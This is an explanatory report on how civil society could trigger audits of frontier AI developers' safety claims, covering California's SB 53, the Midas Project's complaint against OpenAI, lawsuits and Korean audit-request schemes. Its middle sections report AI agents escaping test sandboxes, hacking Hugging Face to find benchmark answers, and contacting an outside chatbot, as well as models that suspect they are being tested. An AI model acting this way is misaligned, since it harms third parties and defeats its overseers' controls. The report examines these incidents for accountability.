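# Audits of AI developers' safety claims triggered by civil society

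## What a participatory audit is, and what AI developers claim about safety

In a participatory audit, citizens or civil society organisations help choose the subject, supply evidence or take part in the examination. Public auditors have tried this in audits of city streets in Latvia and university spending in the Netherlands. Participatory audits could in principle also cover frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. These companies publish statements about how dangerous their models are, how well their safeguards work and whether they have followed their own safety rules. Customers, governments and the public rely on these statements but mostly cannot check them.

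### What counts as an audit

INTOSAI, the international body of supreme audit institutions (each country's highest public auditor), sets the professional standards for public auditing. Its *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) defines an audit as a systematic and objective process of gathering and weighing evidence to determine whether information or actual conditions match established criteria. The criteria can come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or an organisation's own rules. Without criteria, an examiner can describe conditions but cannot judge whether they are as they should be.

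The AI field uses "audit" more loosely. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) counts exploratory tests and monitoring as audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from evaluation and verification, which is more useful here. An evaluation measures or characterises the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it, and verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims so that other people can rely on the result. For example, an evaluation might find that a model solves 60 of 100 hacking exercises. An auditor would check whether the company ran the test it described, reported the whole result and then followed its own rules for a model with that score.

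An audit does not need a suspect or an injured party, and it normally ends in a published conclusion. A regulator's investigation usually starts from a suspected breach of the law and can end in a penalty. In a lawsuit, a court decides a claimant's case against a defendant and may order a remedy. These categories can overlap. INTOSAI notes that in some countries the supreme audit institution is itself a court, with judges who have authority over public officials.

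Audits also differ in who does the measuring. INTOSAI calls an audit an attestation engagement when the organisation measures itself and the auditor checks the result. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor chooses the subject and criteria and does the measuring. The conclusion may carry limited assurance, meaning that the auditor came across nothing to suggest a breach, or reasonable assurance, a positive statement that the organisation complies in all material respects, but neither is a guarantee.

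### Adding a fourth party

An ordinary audit has three parties. The auditee is the organisation whose conduct or claims are examined. The audit body, which may be a public authority or an independent firm or nonprofit, decides on the examination and carries it out. The last party is the people who rely on the result, such as a parliament, investors or the general public. They wait for the report and have little say over what it covers.

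Civil society can join as a fourth party, either by supplying evidence or by starting the process. For example, Latvia's State Audit Office sought evidence from an association called City for People for its 2019 audit of Riga's transport infrastructure. According to OECD's *Increasing the impact of supreme audit institutions through external engagement* (2024), the auditors invited the association to set out the problems that residents saw in the streets, and later went through their findings with it, down to particular stretches of road. This goes further than the more common practice, in which civil society groups use a finished audit report to monitor the government. *Citizen Participatory Audit in the Philippines* contrasts that practice with joint audits, where citizens sit on the audit team.

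It is rarer for civil society to start an audit, at least in Europe. Twenty-seven European audit institutions answered the OECD's survey. Of those that work with outside groups, 63% involve them in planning an audit but only 32% in choosing the topic, and just three institutions reported any kind of participatory audit. None pointed to a law that gives civil society a formal role. North Macedonia's institution accepts proposals through an "audit request" page on its website, but this is weaker than standing, the legal right to start a review. An audit body must give at least a decision to someone with standing, but it can disregard a proposal.

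### Four stages

Schemes of this kind vary a great deal in their legal form, but the same four stages serve to describe them all.

1. Trigger: the act that obliges or allows an audit body to consider opening a review, such as a petition or a complaint. Standing settles who may perform it.
2. Admission: the audit body applies an admissibility test, the conditions a submission must meet before anyone considers its substance. The core of a good submission is a substantiated finding, meaning a specific allegation with evidence that someone else can check.
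3. Examination: the audit body gathers its own evidence, with access to records, staff and systems that are closed to the people who raised the matter.
4. Response: the auditee, or an authority above it, must answer the findings by correcting the fault or explaining why it will not.

In an invented town, the council announces that a contractor has resurfaced twelve streets with five centimetres of asphalt, as the contract requires, and within a year one of the streets cracks. The town's charter lets any fifty residents ask the municipal auditor for a review, so the residents collect signatures. Their request qualifies because it names the street and the contract clause and reports three core samples that an engineer measured at three centimetres, a test that anyone with a drill could repeat. A letter that only called the roads a disgrace would not qualify. The auditor then checks the invoices,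 the delivery notes and the inspector's approval, drills the other eleven streets and finds thin asphalt on four of them. The council has sixty days to tell a public meeting whether it will recover the money. Without the right to see the invoices, the auditor could confirm that the asphalt was thin but couldn't find out who had known about it. The council could ignore her report if it had no duty to reply.

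In practice, participatory audits often stall over access to data. The Netherlands Court of Audit wanted members of student councils to join its audit of extra spending on teaching quality at their own universities. Dutch law required the universities' permission before anyone other than the court's auditors could see the data, and almost all the universities refused. The court had the power to continue without the students, so it audited 39 institutions alone and found that only a third of the stated investments met the criteria.

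### The documents behind the claims

Frontier developers make most of their safety claims in frontier safety frameworks and system cards. A frontier safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it requires at each capability threshold. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), for example, OpenAI announced that it would treat the product as "High" in biological and chemical capability, which triggered the safeguards required at that threshold.

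A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, includes chapters on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), health advice, invented facts, obedience to restrictions and deception of users. In auditing terms, the framework supplies the criteria and the card is the company's measurement of itself against them. This is roughly an attestation engagement without the auditor, although cards often include results from outside testers.

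### Capability, safeguards and compliance

A capability claim is a statement about what a model can or cannot do, and the reassuring ones tend to say that a model cannot do something yet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 sorts chemical and biological capability into two levels. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, while a model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, places that model at CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because it still had several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1.

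Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the card's evidence. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants reported that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have changed it.

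An outsider can read such numbers and judge whether the reasoning holds, but testing the model is harder. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as one underlying model, with strict safeguards in Fable, which anyone can use, and looser ones in Mythos, which organisations must apply to use. Since Fable blocks most biology research tasks, the public cannot test the capability in question. A proper check would need Mythos, the participants' full reports and the graders' scores. Even that check may be inconclusive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the output of both versions showed suspicion of being tested more often than that of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

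A safeguards claim concerns the measures meant to keep a capable model from doing harm. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, even though they blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing. The public can test this kind of claim more easily, because anyone with an account can send requests and see what gets through. One serious jailbreak that others can reproduce would be strong evidence against the claim, and would make a good substantiated finding, but even a hundred failed attempts would be only weak evidence for it. The block rate comes from Anthropic's own traffic, so only someone with access to its logs could confirm it or find out how many harmful requests the filters miss. Developers do sometimes volunteer bad news about their safeguards. In its November card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that resistance to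 jailbreaks had regressed and that it adjusted the models' refusals in response.

A compliance claim is a company's statement that it has followed its own framework by running the tests, reading the thresholds as written and applying the safeguards they call for. A watchdog's complaint against OpenAI under California's frontier AI law concerns a claim of this type. Another current example comes from Anthropic, whose policy contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold applies once the company would "observe or expect" a specified acceleration. Anthropic stated that internal use of Mythos 5.2 did not double the pace of its research. The estimate in the model's card, as thezvi reports it, was a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 reruns of the calculation came out at 2 or more. He argued that nobody could confidently rule out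 a doubling on those figures. By his account, Anthropic updated the prospectus for its share offering the day after the release to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, had examined the same matter from inside. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and thought the threshold had already been crossed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's wider study estimated that progress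 was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate includes newer, unreleased models, so it does not refute Anthropic's claim about Mythos 5.2.

Compliance claims are therefore the easiest to challenge without inside access, since readers can compare the public rules with the company's public account of itself. Settling the challenge requires scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

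### Who gets to ask the question

METR was there because Anthropic had invited it, which is normal. Brundage and colleagues write that developers grant inside access through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that do such assessments, so they have an interest in seeing more of them. Developers also have no general duty to grant access. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described the sharing of models with British and American government testers as voluntary and reported worries in civil society that Google DeepMind was failing to keep its commitments.

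An assessor who needs a developer's invitation may go easy on that developer. Stein and colleagues, who compared audit regimes in nine industries, cite earlier research to argue that auditors tend to be lenient when the organisation they audit selects them, because they want the next contract. METR's conduct is some evidence against this, since it disagreed with Anthropic in public and had secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made. But an assessor can reach its conclusions independently and still have no say in what it is asked to assess. Anthropic chose to open its research pace to review, and someone with a well-documented doubt about its biology tests has no comparable way to get those examined. Letting outsiders trigger an audit would provide one.

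The most serious objection is confidentiality. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is a strong one against publishing the evidence but much weaker against letting civil society trigger an audit, because the person who brings a finding need not be the person who sees the files. In the Dutch audit, the universities could shut out the students but still had to deal with the court.

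Abuse and cost are harder objections to dismiss. Public auditors told the OECD that they feared pressure to take up particular topics, groups that lacked objectivity or were too close to a political party, and requests beyond their capacity. In AI, a rival firm might also request an audit to tie up a competitor. Audits are also expensive. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. A strict admissibility test would keep out many weak or malicious requests, but it could also keep out sound ones. Unlike the residents of the invented town, who could drill their own road, people outside a developer cannot run an unreleased model, so those with good grounds for suspicion may be unable to produce the evidence needed to trigger an audit.

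## A watchdog's complaint against OpenAI under California's frontier AI law

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. A year earlier this would have been a complaint about a broken promise, but SB 53, a California law that took effect in January, requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The accusation became an early test of whether an outside group could use that law to get a compliance claim examined.

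### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

The act places its main duties on "large frontier developers", according to the copy in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it.

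The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

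The act requires a framework to cover ten matters, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The company sets the thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses one. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. For example, if a framework promises two weeks of outside testing before every release, the company may delete that promise and explain why, but it may not skip the testing while the promise is still on its website.

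The act also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The act makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It makes no such exception for failing to follow a framework, which matters in the OpenAI dispute.

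The law requires some disclosures that critics can use. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can do this in a system card. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must keep the full version for five years, so it should still be available to later investigators.

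Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties, and he can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The act does not require an outside audit.

Outsiders have one formal channel under the act. Anyone may report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, giving the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. The office must review reports from developers, but it "may" review those from the public and is not required to, and it does not have to reply to anyone. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, without names, of the incidents it has reviewed. A company's failure to follow its framework does not in itself count as a critical safety incident, so this channel was of little use to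 the Midas Project.

Employees have stronger rights than outside groups that suspect a violation, which are not entitled to a review or even an acknowledgement. The act protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they go to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the inquiry.

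### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was its first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, meaning OpenAI treated it as capable enough to facilitate significant cyber harm. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. They are different from the filters that stop a customer from using a model to break into a bank.

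The Midas Project alleged that the model had crossed the threshold and that OpenAI had apparently released it without the misalignment safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. As Nolan reports the reply, the company did not argue that it had the safeguards in place. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it released with the model.

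The concession did not satisfy the critics. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. He knows the law well but is hardly neutral, since the California Legislature's analysis lists Encode as one of the bill's sponsors. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

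OpenAI's two statements about the wording are hard to reconcile. If the clause is ambiguous, the Midas Project's reading is possible, and OpenAI cannot simply call it wrong. But a company that chose in good faith between two plausible readings looks less culpable than one that ignored a clear rule. The timing counts against OpenAI, since the phrase Nolan quotes, "in conjunction with", comes from the safety report that accompanied the model, and an explanation published with a release is weak evidence of what the company's rule meant before then.

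SB 53 does not specify who should resolve such a doubt, so a court would have to decide what the framework required. If OpenAI's explanation changed the rule, the company had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. If it only explained the rule, the question is whether the existing text already contained the autonomy condition. Good faith would help OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public, but the act has no express good-faith defence to a charge of non-compliance.

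OpenAI could still be in breach on its own reading if the model had long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. It relied on proxy evaluations, which test abilities that it takes to indicate autonomy, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project's point about the earlier model gives some reason to suspect autonomy, but a model can lead a public benchmark without reaching the level that OpenAI had in mind. Anyone trying to settle the matter would want the proxy results, the score that would have counted as autonomy and a record of what the experts said.

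The Midas Project therefore had a good case for a review, though it had not proved a breach. It had identified a rule, a model and a step that OpenAI had allegedly not taken, which would satisfy most reasonable admissibility tests.

California had no such test to apply. The Attorney General's office told Nolan, who had asked about the allegation, that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency, but could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. Her article describes a public accusation and mentions no formal filing with the state. No penalty or public finding is known to have followed. The office may have looked into the matter and found nothing, may still be looking or may never have opened a file. The Midas Project has no right to learn which, because it lacks the standing that would have entitled it to a decision.

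The dispute also shows a weakness in holding companies to frameworks they write themselves. A precise framework makes breaches easy to prove, so a cautious lawyer may prefer a vague one. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the suspected violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company can adopt almost any plan it likes and amend it when necessary. That freedom to amend gives companies less excuse for vagueness. But an unclear clause matters only if someone presses the developer on it, and the act gives no outsider that job.

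### The Hugging Face incident

Five months later, OpenAI lost control of AI agents, systems that carry out long chains of actions on their own, while testing how well they could hack. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the platform's reconstruction of the attack, which recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agent guessed that the platform might hold the solutions and went looking for them instead of solving the problem it had been set.

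The agent escaped its sandbox, a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, and reached an outside machine. From there it exploited two flaws in the software that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. One exposed files containing credentials, and the other let the agent run its own code on a production system. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agent had reached was five datasets that appeared to be linked to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its part in it on 21 July.

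The incident involved later models than GPT-5.3-Codex, so it cannot settle the February dispute. But it involved the kind of hazard that misalignment safeguards are meant to address.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which relays Politico's reporting, the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. This is mostly because of how the 2025 act defines a critical safety incident.

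| What counts as a critical safety incident | How the July incident compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No report of death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about | No report of harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no report of injury |
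| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The provision on deception leaves some room for doubt. ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception of the developer, so the exception for tests designed to elicit the behaviour might not apply. But the state would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and had not merely found a flaw in the sandbox.

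The act's publication rules also did not cover one of the models involved, which was an internal research model. A developer must publish a report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. The act requires periodic summaries of the risks of internal use, but developers submit these confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services.

The incident may still be subject to enforcement. According to the text in AGORA, a company's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the company must comply with its framework. If OpenAI broke one of its own rules on internal testing, the Attorney General could seek a penalty whether or not there was a reportable incident. That would be the same type of claim the Midas Project made in February, and someone would again have to compare the framework with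 what the company had done.

In late August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It proposed that developers monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The legislative session was in its final days, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

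### From a letter to a lawsuit

Officials in other states had already reacted. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter dated 3 August and signed by the attorneys general of fifteen states, not including California. The signatories wrote that OpenAI may have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. They asked the company to preserve eleven categories of material, from records of the intrusion to staff complaints about test safeguards. They also asked it to stop evaluations that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely.

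The letter made accusations and demands but contained no findings by the states themselves. It relied on press reports, OpenAI's public account and Hugging Face's technical timeline. An outside finding had therefore helped to prompt official action within three weeks, although no procedure required it. Watchdogs rarely have evidence like the timeline. Hugging Face, the target of the attack, could read the traces on its own servers, while the Midas Project had to infer from public documents that something was missing.

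California opened its own formal investigation. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced at the start of October that the office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. This gave the state access close to an auditor's. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports the office's complaint that OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions" about other incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

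On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, the suit accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two legal claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

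Part of the case concerns a safety claim that an auditor might check. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports an allegation that OpenAI assured the public it was testing under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. A reviewer with access to the monitoring logs could have checked that assurance against the facts before July.

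According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time the state sued. The larger figure, which drew the most attention, comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state and counts losses of control, which were not necessarily successful attacks. If both numbers are right, an outside group that relied on OpenAI's publications would have known about roughly a third of the cases.

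California also cites an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that an agent left its sandbox during a training run and contacted an external chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If the state can prove this, the gap between detecting the misbehaviour and stopping it would be more useful for judging safeguards than the headline count.

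These are all allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out his company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the incident (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, which covers Bonta's newsletter of 22 November, mentions no ruling.

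Press accounts of the suit do not mention SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so breaches of other statutes could support the claim, but the reported case is based on unsafe testing and misleading assurances. The accounts also do not credit any civil society group with a finding that led to the suit. The evidence they describe comes largely from OpenAI's own disclosures, both to the public and to investigators. After suing, the Attorney General's office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, which lets outsiders contribute evidence but gives them no say in what the state examines.

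The older law offers the state stronger remedies in some respects. California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 provides for neither remedy when a developer breaks its framework. The older law's penalties are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of people a statement misled.

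The July incident was far more serious than the omission alleged in February, and a prosecutor with limited staff would reasonably put it first, so this order of priorities does not show that the state responds only to disasters. Still, the Midas Project raised its concern before anything had visibly gone wrong, when a review might have done the most good, and the law left the decision to act entirely to the Attorney General.

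### Nonprofits go to court themselves

Four days before the state sued, a group of nonprofits filed its own lawsuit, which did not depend on the Attorney General. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the plaintiffs include Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Like the state, they filed in San Francisco, rely on California's law against unfair business practices and allege a public nuisance. Their evidence includes incidents in which models escaped from test environments and warnings from company leaders, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, that AI could destroy civilisation.

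A lawsuit has an advantage over the Midas Project's accusation because a court must respond to it. If the case survives the early stages, the plaintiffs may also be able to demand internal documents from the companies. But they first need standing. Since California voters narrowed the Unfair Competition Law in 2004, private plaintiffs, unlike the Attorney General, have had to show that they lost money or property through the practice in question. Reports of the filing do not explain what loss the nonprofits claim, which is an obvious point for the companies to challenge.

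The remedy the nonprofits want may prove a larger obstacle. They are asking for an order that would bar all five companies from further development of the most advanced models. A judge who thought that excessive could refuse it without deciding whether a particular safety claim was true. The Midas Project asked a much narrower question about one clause and one model, and an examiner with the right documents could probably have answered it in weeks.

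Florida has asked for something closer to an audit. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in June over harms he attributes to ChatGPT, and in September he asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI responded that it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that standards should apply to the whole industry. The motion was still pending in November, when Hindustan Times reported on the nonprofits' suit.

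## Public requests for a review: South Korea, Argentina and the United Kingdom

The Midas Project made its accusation against OpenAI in public because California gave it no way to request a review that the state would have to answer. Other governments have created such a process. South Korea lets a group of 300 adults ask the state auditor to examine a public body. Argentina's auditor invites civil society organisations to propose subjects for its annual plan, and the United Kingdom lets expert organisations file "super-complaints" with a regulator. The Korean and Argentine schemes deal with public bodies, whereas the newest British one covers online platforms and so is closer to what a scheme for frontier developers might look like. It has been in force for less than a year.

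### Korea's two kinds of request

The public can ask South Korea's supreme audit institution, the Board of Audit and Inspection, for an audit in two ways. Park, who directs one of the board's audit request divisions, compares them in *Board of Audit and Inspection of Korea (BAI) Audit Request System*.

| | Citizen request | Public-interest request |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2002, by an anti-corruption act | 1996, by the board's own regulation |
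| Who may ask | 300 adults | 300 adults, civil society organisations of that size, heads of public bodies, local councils |
| Subject | Illegal conduct or corruption in a public body | The same, plus maladministration, waste of public money and other harm to the public interest |
| Who decides whether to audit | A committee of four outside experts and three of the board's executives | The board alone |
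| Requests received | 20 to 40 a year | 16 in 1996, 126 in 2005, 170 in 2020 |

Park gives the minimum age as 19, while Kim, in *[News Terms] Public Audit Filed Due to Neglect of Jeonse Fraud Victims*, gives it as 18. According to the World Bank (2016), organisations must have more than 300 members.

Outsiders hold a majority when the committee decides on a citizen request, but they have no say over a public-interest request. Kim adds that public-interest requests cannot concern matters that are under investigation or before a court or appeal body. This rule stops people from using an audit to reopen a case they are losing, but it could also block important requests. If California had such a rule, nobody could have requested an audit of the Hugging Face incident once the Attorney General had opened his investigation of OpenAI.

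Most requests do not lead to an audit. Park counts 400 requests between 2002 and 2017, and the board carried out audits in response to 64 of them (16%). He calls these public-interest requests, but the board received 126 of those in 2005 alone, so the total more likely refers to citizen requests. The Asia Business Daily's *Assemblyman So Byeong-cheol Files National Audit Request* reports similarly low figures from a member of parliament. About one citizen request in ten had led to an audit, and none had in the year he was describing. For public-interest requests, the rate was 21% over ten years but 7% in that year.

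The politician, So Byeong-cheol, blamed excessively strict requirements and reviews. The figures alone can't prove him right, because weak requests could produce the same rate. Park mentions a growing number of requests about local disputes, such as where to put a landfill, and about contested projects such as new airports. Some of these requests may reflect disagreements over policy, with no wrongdoing for an auditor to find.

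The board is also slow. It is supposed to decide within a month of receiving a public-interest request whether to open an audit. But Edaily's *‘남엔 엄격·자신엔 관대’ 감사원, 공익감사 66% 법정 시한 넘겨* (2026) reported in October that the board had missed the processing deadline in its own rules for 66% of these requests and had neglected its duty to tell the requesters why.

A request that the board accepts can still achieve a good deal. Park gives the example of Jangjeom, a village in the south-west, which he chose to show his institution at its best. The village had 99 inhabitants in 2017, of whom 22 had been diagnosed with cancer and 14 of those had died. A fertiliser factory had operated nearby from 2009 to 2016. Residents had complained to the city government about the stench for more than three years, but the city maintained that the plant had caused no environmental problems. In April 2019 they asked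 the board to audit the city and the province for failing to supervise the factory. The board found that official negligence had contributed to the cluster of cancers and recommended disciplinary action. The environment ministry separately confirmed a link between the factory and the cancers in November 2019.

### A request about the president's new office

In 2022 South Korea's new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, moved his office to Yongsan, a district of central Seoul, and took over the foreign minister's former residence. Doubts soon arose about the costs and the choice of builders. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), a civic group, announced a citizen audit request on 28 September and filed it two weeks later in the name of 723 people, more than twice the number required. PSPD's *대통령실 이전 국민감사청구 일부 기각 · 각하에 대해 헌법소원심판 청구* (2023) lists the dates of what followed.

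On 25 October the board asked PSPD to substantiate its claims further, and the group responded on 8 November. On 14 November the board announced that its decision would be late because it needed information from the agencies concerned. PSPD then presented an appeal signed online by 5,587 people. The board issued its decision on 14 December, nine weeks after the filing.

The review committee agreed to examine whether officials had abused their power or broken the law in deciding on the move, and whether there had been corruption in the building contracts. It refused to examine how officials had estimated, budgeted and spent the money, because it said there was no clear standard for calculating the cost. PSPD pointed out that the presidential office had itself put the cost at 49.6 billion won. The committee also turned down complaints about the hiring of presidential staff and their outside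 jobs. According to PSPD, the committee's only reason for declining the hiring complaint was that the agency that investigates senior officials had seen no need for a case. But a decision not to pursue a criminal investigation does not show that the office hired people properly, which audits ordinarily check.

In February 2023 PSPD challenged the refusals in the Constitutional Court, arguing that they breached the rights to information and petition. It had received an answer on each item, with reasons that anyone could inspect and criticise. The Midas Project could not have brought an equivalent challenge, because California had given it no decision.

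The board published its report in September 2024, almost two years after the request. It found that the state had lost more than 1.5 billion won in the move and cautioned the presidential office, according to *Discipline must start with the presidential office (KOR)*, a newspaper editorial carried by Daum. The office responded that the audit had confirmed there was no favouritism. The report did not fully explain how the builders had been chosen, and critics called the audit lenient.

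Special prosecutors now allege that the leniency was deliberate. The Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecution Indicts Byeongho Yoo for "Lenient Presidential Residence Audit"* (2026) reports their case against Yoo Byeong-ho, then the board's secretary general. They say that in early 2023, at the request of the president's staff, he forbade the auditors to send official document requests to the presidential secretariat, question its personnel or interview the builders in person. The auditors reportedly withdrew summonses they had already issued.

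The prosecutors have also charged two of the board's audit managers. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *종합특검, ‘관저 감사보고서 조작’ 감사원 간부 기소* reports the allegation that the two wrote a conclusion favourable to 21gram, the interior design firm that ran the residence project, before anyone had questioned the people involved. The board's commissioners put that conclusion on hold in May 2024, but the managers allegedly drafted it again before the auditors began further inquiries. One of the managers is also accused of passing evidence and internal findings to 21gram and the presidential office.

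The auditors may also have received false evidence. Yeo (2026), in *Testimony alleges false statements in residence audit*, describes the testimony of a builder whose company had lent its name to 21gram, which lacked the necessary construction licence. He told the court that a presidential office official had dictated his written reply to the auditors. In it, he claimed that his firm had done the work itself and that the security service had discarded the records, but he testified that both claims were false.

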